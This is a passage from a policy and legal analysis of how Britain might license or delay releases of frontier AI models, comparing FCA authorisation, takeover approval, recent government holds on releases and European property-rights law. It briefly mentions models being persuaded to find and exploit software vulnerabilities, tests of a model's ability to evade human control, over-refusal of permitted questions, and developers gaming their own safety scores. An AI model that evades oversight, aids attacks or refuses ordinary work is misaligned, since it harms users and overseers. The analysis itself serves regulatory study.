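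The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which the MHRA set up, proposed another way to approve products whose risks emerge in use. New models would start with a restricted authorisation and work under close supervision until they proved safe enough for wider use (MHRA, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, 2026). The commission also wanted continuous monitoring and stronger enforcement powers. The government accepted all 44 recommendations in October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations*, 2026).

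For a frontier model, the first stage could be trusted access for a few hundred organisations. A hospital can learn a lot about an AI tool's errors within months by comparing the tool's diagnoses with its doctors' findings. Vetted companies would reveal much less about how criminals might use a model, because few of them would try to misuse it. The authority would need to pay skilled testers to attack the model during that stage, and should not treat a few months without reported misuse as proof that the model is safe.

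## Authorisation and ownership approval in financial services

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees most British financial services, mainly judges firms, whereas regulators of medicines and takeovers judge each product or deal. Once an insurance broker has the right permission, it can offer a new policy without asking the FCA first, although a few products, such as investment funds for the general public, need their own approval. A similar AI law would license the developer and then let it launch most models without waiting for approval.

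### What a firm must show

The *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* bans anyone from carrying on a regulated activity in the UK, such as taking deposits or advising on investments, without authorisation or an exemption. Breaking this "general prohibition" is a crime, and the offender may be unable to enforce the contracts it made. An authorised firm has a permission that lists the regulated activities it may carry on. A firm that goes beyond this list also breaks the Act, but usually faces regulatory penalties rather than prosecution.

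To get permission, a firm must meet the threshold conditions, minimum standards that still apply after authorisation. HM Treasury's *Creating a Provisional Licences Authorisation Regime* (2025) gives adequate resources and the fitness of key people as examples. The FCA must also be able to supervise the firm effectively, the business model must be suitable, and a British company must have its head office in the UK. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, leads on banks and insurers.

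The FCA also vets the senior managers who run authorised firms. In 2024–25, 6,252 of 6,780 applications for these posts succeeded, according to the FCA's *Theme 1* authorisation statistics.

### From application to tribunal

FCA staff check that an application is complete, question the firm and assess it against the threshold conditions. They can grant the permission the firm asked for, grant a narrower one or refuse. Before narrowing or refusing a permission, they must send the firm a warning notice under section 55X of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The firm can respond before the FCA issues its decision notice. After that notice, the firm normally has 28 days to take the case to the Upper Tribunal.

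The tribunal goes further than judicial review because it hears the case afresh and can consider evidence the FCA never saw. If it disagrees with a licensing decision, it sends the case back with findings that the FCA must follow, though the firm cannot normally recover damages. For AI, a tribunal with expert members could examine whether a model helps attackers, a question that judges in a judicial review would normally leave to the authority.

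Any review of a decision to delay a model's release would have to work quickly. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) records that the FCA's internal committee on contested enforcement cases took an average of 10.1 months to conclude cases that went to a panel, and any tribunal hearing comes after that. In the same year, the tribunal ruled on six matters the committee had decided. It agreed each time that the FCA was right to act, but changed some of the penalties.

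### Permission with conditions

The FCA can attach a limitation to a firm's permission, for example restricting it to professional clients. It can also impose a requirement that the firm do something or not do something, such as a ban on handling clients' money. It can add either after authorisation, with immediate effect if it reasonably considers that necessary. New banks can start with a restricted permission, typically taking no more than £50,000 in total deposits while they finish building their systems.

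Ministers want to offer other start-ups something similar. Under HM Treasury's plan, a firm could hold a provisional licence for up to 18 months and would have to meet the threshold conditions only for that period. The FCA would limit how much business the firm did and monitor it closely. A firm that had not received full authorisation by the end would have to wind down, unless it had applied in good time and the FCA was late in deciding. Products whose harm might appear only after the licence expired, such as pension advice, would probably not qualify.

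Firms cannot yet apply for the new licence because it depends on the Financial Services and Markets Bill. In June a minister told the Lords that clauses 29 and 30 would create the licence (transcript, Parallel Parliament). The bill started in the Lords (UK Parliament) and had not become law by early November.

Cryptoasset firms are moving to full authorisation. At present most need only register with the FCA under money laundering rules. From 25 October 2027, firms that run trading platforms or hold customers' cryptoassets will need permission under the 2000 Act, and their existing registrations will not convert automatically. The FCA scheduled the application window for September 2026 to February 2027, and existing firms that apply in that window can generally keep trading until they get a decision. An AI law would need a similar arrangement for developers whose models were already on sale.

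### Approvals, refusals and withdrawals

In 2024–25, 62% of applications from new firms succeeded (1,109 of 1,784), and most of the others were withdrawn. A firm that expects a refusal has good reason to withdraw, since it may later have to disclose a formal refusal to other regulators. Counting only refusals therefore makes the FCA look much more lenient than it is. Insurance Age's *FCA updates approach to authorisation* reports just 11 refusals among more than 4,400 applications decided in 2017–18. FF News' *No peer to peer applications rejected by the FCA but majority are* reports that by June 2018 the FCA had refused none of the 373 applications it had received from peer-to-peer lenders, but the applicants had withdrawn 310.

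MLex's *UK asset managers see best practices to get watchdog's authorization* (2026) reports that firms withdrew 40 applications in the year to September 2025 because of poor or incomplete information, so a withdrawal does not necessarily mean the business was dangerous.

Withdrawals fell from 809 in 2023–24 to 389 in 2025–26. The FCA attributes this to better-prepared applicants, and use of its pre-application service rose by 247%. But early advice can also persuade weak applicants not to apply, and these figures don't include those firms. Salem and Borley (2026), in *The parliamentary bill that could speed up the FCA*, complain that the FCA can also gain time by labelling an application incomplete or treating it as never received.

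The FCA approved 13 firms for crypto registration in the year to April 2026 and rejected one, compared with nine rejections a year earlier, according to City AM's *Cryptoasset approvals surge as FCA softens stance*. Applications fell from 27 to 22, perhaps because the earlier rejections had deterred some firms. These numbers are small enough for a few cases to noticeably affect the results, and an AI authority would have even fewer applicants. It should publish how many developers withdrew or changed their plans after talking to officials, as well as how many it refused.

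### Buying a stake in an authorised firm

Anyone who plans to buy a significant stake in an authorised firm, usually 10% or more of the shares or votes, must notify the regulator and wait. The regulator has 60 working days from receiving a complete notification, can pause that period once to ask for information, and loses the right to object if it misses the deadline. The FCA closed 1,221 of these cases during the year, only one of them late, according to its *Authorisations operating service metrics Q4 2025/26*. In the final quarter the median case took 41 calendar days from first receipt, including any time spent waiting for missing information.

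The regulator can object only if the notification is incomplete or it has reasonable grounds based on these matters:

- the buyer's reputation
- the reputation and experience of the people who would run the firm
- the buyer's financial soundness
- the firm's ability to keep meeting its prudential rules, such as those on capital
- whether the new group's structure would allow effective supervision
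- suspected money laundering or terrorist financing.

The regulator must ignore the economic needs of the market, so it cannot block a purchase on the grounds that Britain already has enough banks. It can attach conditions only if it would otherwise object. A buyer that completes the purchase before getting approval commits a criminal offence. The regulator can then freeze the buyer's voting rights and ask a court to order a sale, but the purchase is not automatically void.

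A closed list would suit decisions about AI developers too, because it would leave less room for political influence. Ownership would also matter in AI licensing, since a new owner could cut the safety team or share the weights with another part of its group. The National Security and Investment Act requires notification only for stakes above 25% and allows intervention only on national security grounds. A 10% threshold would cover more of the large minority investors in AI companies. But a developer can sell a copy of its weights without selling any shares, so the licence should also require consent for such sales.

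### A licence for AI developers

An AI law based on this system would ban the release of a covered model in the UK by an unlicensed developer. To get a licence, the developer would have to meet conditions like these and continue to meet them:

| Condition | Evidence from the developer | Reason to reconsider the licence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Its staff can find dangerous abilities, including after training away the model's refusals | AISI finds a serious ability that the developer missed |
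| Security | Skilled attackers fail to steal the weights in a test | A theft, or a later test that succeeds |
| Incident response | It can detect misuse, alert the authority and withdraw a model within hours | It reports an incident late |
| Management | A named executive has the power to stop a launch | The company overrules that person without explanation |
| Supervision | AISI can examine any model before release | The company delays or restricts access |

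The licence would also set limits. A developer might be free to launch any model through an app or API if the model scored below agreed levels on tests of hacking, help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control. The developer would file the results on launch day. It would need fresh consent to exceed a limit, connect the model to a new type of tool or publish the model's weights.

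FCA figures suggest that a regulator can decide faster about a firm it already knows. In the first three months of 2026, the median time to decide a new firm's application ranged from 124 to 241 days, depending on the sector. For an existing firm's application to change its permission, the range was 20 to 71 days. Many of those changes were probably minor, so consent for a much more capable model could take longer.

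The benefit of such a licence depends on how accurate the developers' own tests are. In the earlier example of 40 releases a year, two of them dangerous, if these tests were as accurate as the authority's quick screen, developers would send 80% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones to full review. About 0.56 dangerous models a year would still be launched, the same as with a waiting period, but the total delay to harmless models would fall from 832 days to 262 because there would be no 15-day wait.

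If developers' tests flagged only half of the dangerous models, 1.1 would get through, compared with 0.92 under a standstill power. The licence would let fewer through than the standstill power only if the tests flagged more than 60%. Developers would have a commercial reason to report scores just below the limit, so AISI would need to repeat the tests on a random sample of models and on any that scored close to the limit.

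### The launch in ten days under a developer's licence

Suppose the US company already holds a licence, and its new model is above the limit for hacking in AISI's tests but below it in the company's own. The law would need a rule for such disagreements, and the safest would be to count the worse result until the authority decides. The company would then need fresh consent and could not launch the full model on the tenth day. Without applying for an exemption, it could still launch a version that stayed within every limit, perhaps one that could not run code.

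Without such a rule, the authority could impose an immediate requirement not to launch, as the FCA can, and the company could challenge it in the tribunal. The authority would need stronger sanctions than the FCA usually has against a firm that exceeds its permission, so Parliament should make it a criminal offence to launch a model above the limits.

Without a licence, the company could not launch at all, and a 241-day wait would be longer than the six-month lead over open models that CEPS expects. A provisional licence could let it serve a limited number of vetted businesses in the meantime. That licence should not cover open weights, because nobody can recall them once they are released.

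### Sound developers with dangerous models

A sound firm can still release a dangerous model. Authorisation has not prevented misconduct in finance. Barclays, an authorised firm, was fined £42 million by the FCA for failures in its money laundering controls. The problem is greater in AI because a model may have new abilities that surprise even a careful developer. Good procedures make it more likely that someone will notice the danger, but they are not evidence that a particular model is safe.

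The limits partly address this objection, since an unusually capable model would need its own approval. But the flagship models that most worry security officials would probably exceed the limits and still need pre-clearance. The licence would mainly spare developers the wait for smaller models and modest updates. That would still help AISI, which has far fewer staff than the FCA's 5,419 full-time equivalents.

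Licensing could also favour established companies. A licensed developer could launch a modest model immediately while a newcomer waited months for its first licence, whereas under pre-clearance both would wait. Supporters can reply that a high threshold would exempt most start-ups and that provisional licences would help the rest. This reply is weaker for small companies that fine-tune someone else's powerful open model, since they may be unable to afford the testing and security staff. The authority could test such models itself and recover the cost from larger developers.

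Once many businesses rely on a developer, an AI authority may hesitate to revoke the developer's licence. The FCA cancelled 1,264 authorisations in 2025–26, but it also cancels permissions that firms no longer use, so the total is not evidence that it would readily close a major bank. An AI authority could avoid this problem by suspending the developer's right to launch new models while customers kept using the old ones.

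## AI releases that governments have already held back

Since 2023 several governments have delayed or interrupted AI services, mostly without a law designed for that purpose. Only China's filing rules impose a legally binding hold before release. The other governments either restricted a service that people were already using or persuaded a company to wait.

| Case | Basis | What it affected | Length |
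|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection order | A service already running | Four weeks |
| Google's Bard in the EU, 2023 | Regulator's questions, no order | A planned launch | About a month |
| Public AI services in China, since August 2023 | Compulsory assessment and filing | Launches to the Chinese public | Often several months |
| Meta's AI training, 2024 | Regulators' requests, no order | Planned training on users' posts | About three months in the UK, 11 in the EU |
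| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025 | Data protection order | A service already running | No end date |
| Anthropic's Fable 5, 2026 | US export controls | A service three days old | 19 days |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6, 2026 | US government request, no order | General release | 13 days |

### Data protection regulators in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets regulators order a company to stop processing personal data. Italy's regulator, the Garante, used this power against OpenAI on 30 March 2023. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training on personal data and did not check users' ages. OpenAI blocked Italian users from ChatGPT the next day. In April the Garante published a list of changes that would end the order, and OpenAI restored access on 28 April after making enough of them.

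The Garante's order against DeepSeek in January 2025 did not end that way. When the regulator questioned it, DeepSeek said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, which left little to negotiate. Both Italian orders concerned personal data, not dangerous abilities.

Regulators have also caused delays without making an order. Google planned to bring its Bard chatbot to the EU in June 2023, but Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google in the EU, said it had not yet seen the company's assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched it there a month later with extra privacy controls. British users had been able to try Bard since March.

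A year later, on 14 June 2024, Meta paused its plan to train AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in Europe, after the Irish regulator and Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) raised concerns. In September, Meta announced that it would go ahead in the UK with a simpler way for users to object. The ICO stressed that it had not approved the plan. Training in the EU began in May 2025. Although the pause applied to training, Meta said it also delayed the launch of its AI assistant in Europe, because a version without local data would be second-rate. But Meta launched the assistant in the EU two months before training began there.

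### China's filing system

Since 15 August 2023, China has required companies to complete a security assessment and a filing before they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. Regulators read that condition broadly, so it covers most public chatbots. The procedure works as pre-clearance, although the rules call it a filing, because the company must wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China to accept the filing.

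Technical requirements from February 2024 set numerical pass marks. The company must build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of the model's answers to a large sample of these questions must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, but no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The provincial office checks the results and runs its own tests before passing the case to Beijing. Much of this is censorship, since the list of risks begins with threats to state power and "core socialist values". But the limit on refusing permitted questions would be worth copying, because it stops a developer from passing a safety test with a model that refuses almost everything.

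Regulators publish the names of accepted services but not when companies applied, so outsiders cannot calculate an average wait. Lawyers who handle filings commonly estimate several months. Baidu unveiled Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the public on 31 August as one of the first approved services, but most of that wait came before the rules took effect.

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed China's filing process, 238 of them that year. The 2024 figure is about six times the 40 releases in the earlier British example, but checking answers against a list takes much less skill than testing whether a model can break into a network. China also reduces the caseload by letting apps built on an accepted model use a simpler local registration. The rules cover services for the public in China, so a company can use a model internally or serve only foreign customers without filing.

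### The American executive order

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency would decide which models it covered, using a classified benchmark of their hacking abilities. Developers could then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to "other trusted partners". The public might wait longer than 30 days, because those partners would get the model first. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

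The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance, but another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The order also gives companies no rights they could enforce in court.

A developer that stays out of the framework faces no penalty under the order. But Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) warn in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* that it may find it harder to win government contracts or become a trusted partner itself.

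### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

Ten days after the order, the administration used one of those other powers against Anthropic. The company had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It had also given a small group of network defenders Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. US officials and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

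On the evening of 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes his demand that the company obtain a licence, "until further notice", before giving any foreign national access to either model. The restriction covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign staff. Because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, it switched off both models for everyone.

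Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act 2018, which allows controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Others doubted that the power covered the models, because customers use them remotely and export rules do not generally control remote access. Anthropic complied without challenging this in court, so it remains unclear whether the power applies.

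The letter cited a risk that foreign military intelligence would use the models, but Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details. The company later traced the concern to a report by Amazon researchers, who had persuaded Fable to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities and that every model the company tested could write the same code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable removed very little of the danger the report described. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

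The government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos again from 26 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also rejected harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work alongside official testers, and computing power for the testers' research.

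British customers also lost access to Fable, although no British authority had asked for its withdrawal. Customers who could switch to another model still had work to do. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to check for internal tools and automated systems that might still send requests to the suspended models. A hold before release would avoid most of this disruption.

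### The staggered release of GPT-5.6

While Fable was offline, the administration asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. In *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*, Stan (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of talks with the White House Offices of the National Cyber Director and of Science and Technology Policy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would approve access "customer by customer". The Decoder reports that Lutnick then warned the company not to proceed without agreement from more agencies.

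OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) accepted the limited launch as a short-term step but objected to making such a process the "long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders and other users. Government specialists continued testing the model, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer their questions. OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July. The request may have delayed general release by fewer than 13 days, since Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, report that the company planned to have people attack its safeguards for two more weeks before the full launch.

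OpenAI and the White House described the end of the delay differently. OpenAI said that government leaders had given it a green light, according to Fortune (2026). A White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. Both accounts could be legally accurate, since a company can lawfully ignore a request. But OpenAI had just seen the government force a competitor's models off the market, and Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

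The government kept its role in choosing customers after the launch. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 July that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for the partner lists of their cybersecurity programmes. The White House still described participation as voluntary.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework in August but decided not to publish it. Most of what is publicly known comes from people who attended briefings on 4 August and spoke to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). The framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Several officials share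 responsibility for the review, and no single agency is in charge.

The framework excludes open models. This exclusion makes it easier for American developers to compete with Chinese developers that publish their models' weights, but a British law that copied it would not close the gap the Commons committee identified on irreversible release.

Companies that have not been briefed do not know the rules, and even a briefed developer may not know the pass mark. The Next Web reports that the benchmarks and the threshold for coverage are classified, and that officials share them only "as appropriate". In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner. This matters for AISI because Washington has asked to test models before AISI does. In June Gizmodo reported that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main civilian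 testing unit, to stop publishing its reports.

Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the rules (*Complaint*, 2026). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents.

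### The case for informal pressure

Informal pressure can delay a model whose abilities nobody foresaw when Parliament or Congress last legislated. The delay can also be short. GPT-5.6 reached the public 13 days after its preview, whereas the National Security and Investment Act gives officials 30 working days just to decide whether to call in a deal.

Supporters can also point to the quality of the cooperation. Altman said that OpenAI made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with officials, and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). Engineers may speak more freely to testers when their answers cannot become evidence in a licensing dispute. AISI has reason to value that openness because it depends on companies' consent.

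Altman's praise is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI still needed the government's goodwill for its next launch. He also disliked "the government picking the customers", according to teiss, though he said extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea". Cooperation did not protect Anthropic, which had let officials test Fable before launch and received the export control letter three days after the launch. If companies conclude that sharing a model early gives them no protection, they have less reason to share the next one.

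The Cato Institute's objection that there was no public standard or right of appeal applies to OpenAI, which also had no fixed end date for the preview. By contrast, the Garante had given the company a list of changes, which was all it needed to plan ChatGPT's return to Italy. Roytburg and Nolan report critics' concern that an informal system lets a government favour some companies over others. This is a particular problem in Anthropic's case because the company was already in a dispute with the administration over military uses of its models. Without published evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether officials treated Fable more harshly than they would have treated a competitor's model.

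Delaying a release under a statute need not take much longer. The CMA can impose an interim order on merging companies within days, and an AI authority that had already tested a model could act as quickly.

Britain would also find the American approach hard to copy. A company is more likely to agree to a request if the government could make it comply. The Irish regulator and the ICO could have used data protection law against Meta, and the US government had export controls and large contracts. A British minister worried about a model's hacking abilities could not issue a comparable order, so the US company with a launch in ten days could refuse with much less risk.

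A standstill power would give the minister that backing, even if the authority rarely used it. The law could let a developer agree to a delay instead of receiving an order, which would keep much of the speed and cooperation of the GPT-5.6 talks. The authority should have to put any such agreement in writing, with an end date and the test results that would end the delay sooner. If the authority tried to extend the delay, the developer should be able to ask a tribunal to release it from the agreement.

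## Whether a delay interferes with property under the European Convention

A developer that refused to agree to a delay and was then ordered to delay would probably challenge the order under A1P1, the property right in the European Convention on Human Rights. The developer would have to show that it has a possession, that the order interferes with that possession, and that the Convention protects it as a claimant. The court would also have to decide whether the order controls the use of property or takes it away, because that affects whether the state must pay compensation. The court would consider whether the order was justified only after settling these questions.

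### The three rules in A1P1

The European Court of Human Rights, in *Sporrong and Lönnroth v. Sweden* (1982), divided A1P1 into three rules:

- Everyone is entitled to the peaceful enjoyment of their possessions.
- The state may deprive someone of a possession only in the public interest and under conditions set by law.
- The state may control how people use property by enforcing laws it considers necessary in the general interest.

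The rules on deprivation and control are particular applications of the general right to peaceful enjoyment, and judges read them in that light.

In the Swedish case, the authorities gave Stockholm permits to expropriate land in an area due for redevelopment and banned building there. The permits and the ban lasted for years, but the city never took the land, and the owners remained free to sell it. The court still found a breach of the owners' right to peaceful enjoyment of their property, because the permits had made their ownership "precarious and defeasible", meaning that the city could end it whenever it chose. A hold on an AI model could likewise interfere with property even though the developer keeps everything it owns.

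### Weights, copyright and trade secrets

The meaning of "possessions" under the Convention does not depend on how national law classifies an asset. The High Court's *Tobacco Packaging* (2016), a judgment on Britain's plain packaging rules for cigarettes, quotes the test of whether the circumstances as a whole give the claimant a substantive interest that A1P1 protects. A model's weights should meet this test because they can be worth a great deal of money, and the developer controls who uses them and can license or sell them.

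*Anheuser-Busch v Portugal* (2007) supports this broad approach. The American brewer had applied to register "Budweiser" as a trade mark in Portugal, and a Czech rival objected. The European Court of Human Rights held that even the application was a possession because of the financial rights and interests attached to it, but found that Portugal had not breached A1P1.

Copyright would add little to the developer's claim. It may not cover the weights, because a training process rather than a human author sets their values. Even if it does, copyright lets its owner stop others from copying a work but gives no right to publish it. The Court of Appeal made this point about copyright, patents and trade marks in *Tobacco Packaging Appeals* (2016). During a hold, the developer could still sue anyone who copied its model.

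A delay also leaves the developer's trade secrets intact, since keeping a model off the market helps to keep them secret. The developer would have a stronger trade-secret objection to a duty to hand over its weights for testing, particularly if the testers' security was poor.

The government could not win simply by arguing that intellectual property gives no right to sell. The High Court accepted that the economic value of a trade mark lies partly in using it, and the Court of Appeal treated the packaging rules as a control on the use of the tobacco companies' marks. The developer would do best to rely on the weights themselves as the property affected, which it could run for paying customers if there were no delay.

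### Signed contracts and hoped-for sales

The Court of Appeal's *Department for Energy and Climate Change v Breyer Group PLC* (2015) is the closest British guide on lost sales. Under a government scheme, electricity suppliers paid a subsidy of up to 43.3p per kilowatt-hour for power from small solar systems, at a rate fixed for 25 years once a system was running. In October 2011 the government proposed to cut the subsidy to 21p or less from April 2012 for any system not completed by 12 December, six weeks away. This led solar companies to abandon many projects. The courts later ruled that the government had no power to make the change, and 19 companies claimed about £195 million.

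One of them, Homesun, installed panels on customers' roofs under leases and collected the subsidy itself. It had thousands of leases at different stages, and the court's treatment of them would apply quite directly to an AI developer's customer contracts.

| Stage of the lease | Number | Possession? | Equivalent for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homesun had sent it to an interested customer | 5,703 | No | A business has joined the waiting list for a model |
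| Only the customer had signed | 1,774 | Not unless it was already binding | A business has signed an order that the developer has not accepted |
| Both had signed, but the panels were not yet running | 1,974 | Yes, in principle | Both have signed a contract for access to the model |

The court counted an enforceable contract as property, but not a contract a business hopes to win, because the business has already earned the enforceable contract through past work. It made no difference that Homesun could estimate from experience how many of the 5,703 customers would go ahead. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2015), the trial judge also thought it irrelevant whether a company was the preferred bidder for a contract. A letter from a British bank saying it intends to buy access to a new model would therefore probably not count as property.

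A signed contract helps the developer only if the hold affects that contract. If the contract promises a named new model from launch day, the hold stops the developer from keeping that promise. But if the customer agreed to pay for whatever models the developer offers at the time, the developer can perform the contract with its existing models and loses only the extra use it expected the new one to attract.

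### Goodwill and future income

Goodwill is the value of a business's reputation and connections, which bring customers back. In *Van Marle v Netherlands* (1986), the Dutch authorities refused to register several practising accountants under a new system, and their income and the value of their practices fell. The European Court of Human Rights held that the clientele they had built up through their own work was a possession.

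*Ian Edgar (Liverpool) v UK* (2000) shows the limit of that principle. A firearms distributor claimed for lost goodwill after Parliament banned handguns. The court looked at how the company had valued its business and found that part of the claim was really for future profits. Future income becomes a possession only when someone has earned it or has an enforceable claim to it.

British judges have followed this distinction without much enthusiasm. In *Countryside Alliance* (2007), a challenge to the ban on hunting with dogs, Lord Bingham accepted the distinction in the House of Lords but did not find the case law very clear. In *Breyer*, the solar companies argued that the contracts they were about to sign already had value because a buyer would have paid for them. The court saw the economic sense in this argument but rejected it, holding that A1P1 may protect the present value of a business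 that is able to earn profits, but not the present value of the profits themselves.

Suppose the US company with a launch in ten days expected £40 million of British revenue from its new model during a 60-day hold. Its signed contracts, which cover £5 million of this, are possessions, but the £35 million it hoped to win is not. The company could add a claim for goodwill if existing British customers left because of the hold and this reduced what a buyer would pay for its British business. A start-up launching its first model could not make this claim because it would have no existing customers to lose.

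Goodwill that nobody can sell is a harder case. Zafar Malik, a family doctor in London, challenged his suspension from the list of doctors allowed to treat NHS patients in his area. In *R (Malik) v Waltham Forest* (2007), the Court of Appeal held that his place on the list was not a possession, because he could not transfer it and the law forbade doctors to sell the goodwill of an NHS practice. In *Malik v. the United Kingdom* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights put more weight on his underlying practice, which he had built up over almost 30 years to about 1,400 patients. It said that he had goodwill even though he could not sell it, but left open whether this was a possession.

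AI developers can sell their businesses, so they should not have this difficulty. They are more likely to fail for lack of evidence, as the tobacco companies did. The High Court found the tobacco companies' claim for goodwill too general and unsupported by documents, and the judge thought it common sense that they had internal estimates of their losses which they had not shown the court. An AI company would need to produce its own forecasts and customer records, which it might prefer to keep from its competitors.

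### Losing a permission and never having one

In *Tre Traktörer v Sweden* (1989), the authorities withdrew a restaurant's licence to serve alcohol. The European Court of Human Rights held that this interfered with the owner's possessions because it damaged the restaurant's goodwill and value. But Article 1 of Protocol 1 does not give anyone a right to acquire new possessions, so a person with no existing business who is refused a licence has normally not lost a possession.

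The accountants in *Van Marle* had never held the registration they wanted, but they won on this point because the refusal damaged their existing practices. In *Malik*, the European Court of Human Rights said that the possession in these cases is usually the underlying business, and that the state interferes with it by restricting a licence. An established AI developer could therefore complain about a refusal even if it had never held an approval for the new model.

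A developer would still have a better claim under a standstill power than under pre-clearance. Until a standstill order is made, the developer can lawfully launch, and it may have signed contracts on that basis. The order removes that freedom while competitors carry on selling. Under pre-clearance, a developer that trains a model after the law comes into force is never free to sell it without approval, so any contract it signs beforehand depends on an approval it may not get.

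The difference is smaller than it first appears, because the freedom to launch is not a possession. In both cases the developer must rely on its weights, contracts or existing business as its possession. Once Parliament had created a standstill power, developers would also know that an order was possible, and contracts they signed afterwards would carry that risk. The government made a similar argument in the tobacco case, that owning a trade mark never made a company immune from future regulation.

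The position is different for models already on sale when a pre-clearance law takes effect. *Vékony v Hungary* (2015) concerned a family grocer who had sold tobacco under licence for about 20 years and earned roughly a third of the shop's turnover from it. Hungary cancelled the old licences and replaced about 42,000 outlets with about 6,800 new concessions. It refused the grocer a concession without giving reasons, and the business closed. The Strasbourg court treated the loss of the old licence as an interference and found a breach, mainly because the change was hurried and the selection process opaque. Developers could make the same complaint about a British law that withdrew their existing models while they waited for a first approval.

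### Informal warnings and short delays

An authority can interfere with possessions without making an order. The government never carried out its solar proposal, and argued in *Breyer* that a mere proposal could not be an interference. The court held that it could, assuming ministers knew companies would act on the proposal at once and intended them to. It added that many proposals, perhaps most, have no such effect.

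That reasoning could apply to informal pressure of the kind that delayed GPT-5.6 in the United States. If a British minister announced that a company would probably face an order unless it delayed its release, and customers then cancelled their contracts, the company could argue that the announcement itself had interfered with its possessions. Its case would be weaker if officials had asked privately and it could have refused without consequences.

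An interference can also be too brief to count. The Court of Appeal accepted this in *Breyer* but gave no minimum. A 15-day waiting period might fall below the threshold, especially if the developer could serve it while still preparing the launch. Whether the delay causes a loss also matters. Dr Malik's suspension lasted more than a year, but he received 90% of his normal pay. His patient list fell from 1,380 to 1,013, but he could not show that the suspension caused the drop. The European Court of Human Rights therefore found no interference. A developer would find it easier to prove a loss, since nobody would pay it during a hold and a new model's lead over its competitors may last only months.

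### Control of use and deprivation

The plain packaging rules of 2015 required cigarette packs to be drab brown, banned logos, and allowed the brand name only in a standard typeface. The tobacco companies argued that the state had in effect taken their logos, because a logo they could not show to customers was worthless.

The Court of Appeal held that the rules controlled the use of the trade marks but did not deprive the companies of them. The companies still owned the marks, could sell them and could enforce them against counterfeiters. They could also use the marks in the wholesale trade and, for marks registered across the EU, on cigarette packs in at least 25 other member states. The High Court had accepted that the rules substantially reduced the value of the marks, but a large loss of value does not by itself amount to a deprivation.

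The judges relied on earlier cases in which the losses were severe. During the BSE crisis, a ban on selling meat from the heads of cattle put several processing companies out of business, but the ban still counted as a control of use. The nearest precedent for an AI hold may be *Eastside Cheese* (1999), in which a minister banned dealings in cheeses thought to be unsafe. The order paralysed two businesses that processed the cheese. The Court of Appeal classed the order as a control of use, partly because it did not transfer ownership and aimed to restrict the use of property in the public interest.

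The European Court of Human Rights will treat people as deprived of their property if they still legally own it but can do nothing useful with it. In 1967 the Greek state gave private land to its navy, which built a base and a holiday resort for officers there. The owners kept their title but could neither use the land nor sell it, and the Court held that this was de facto expropriation.

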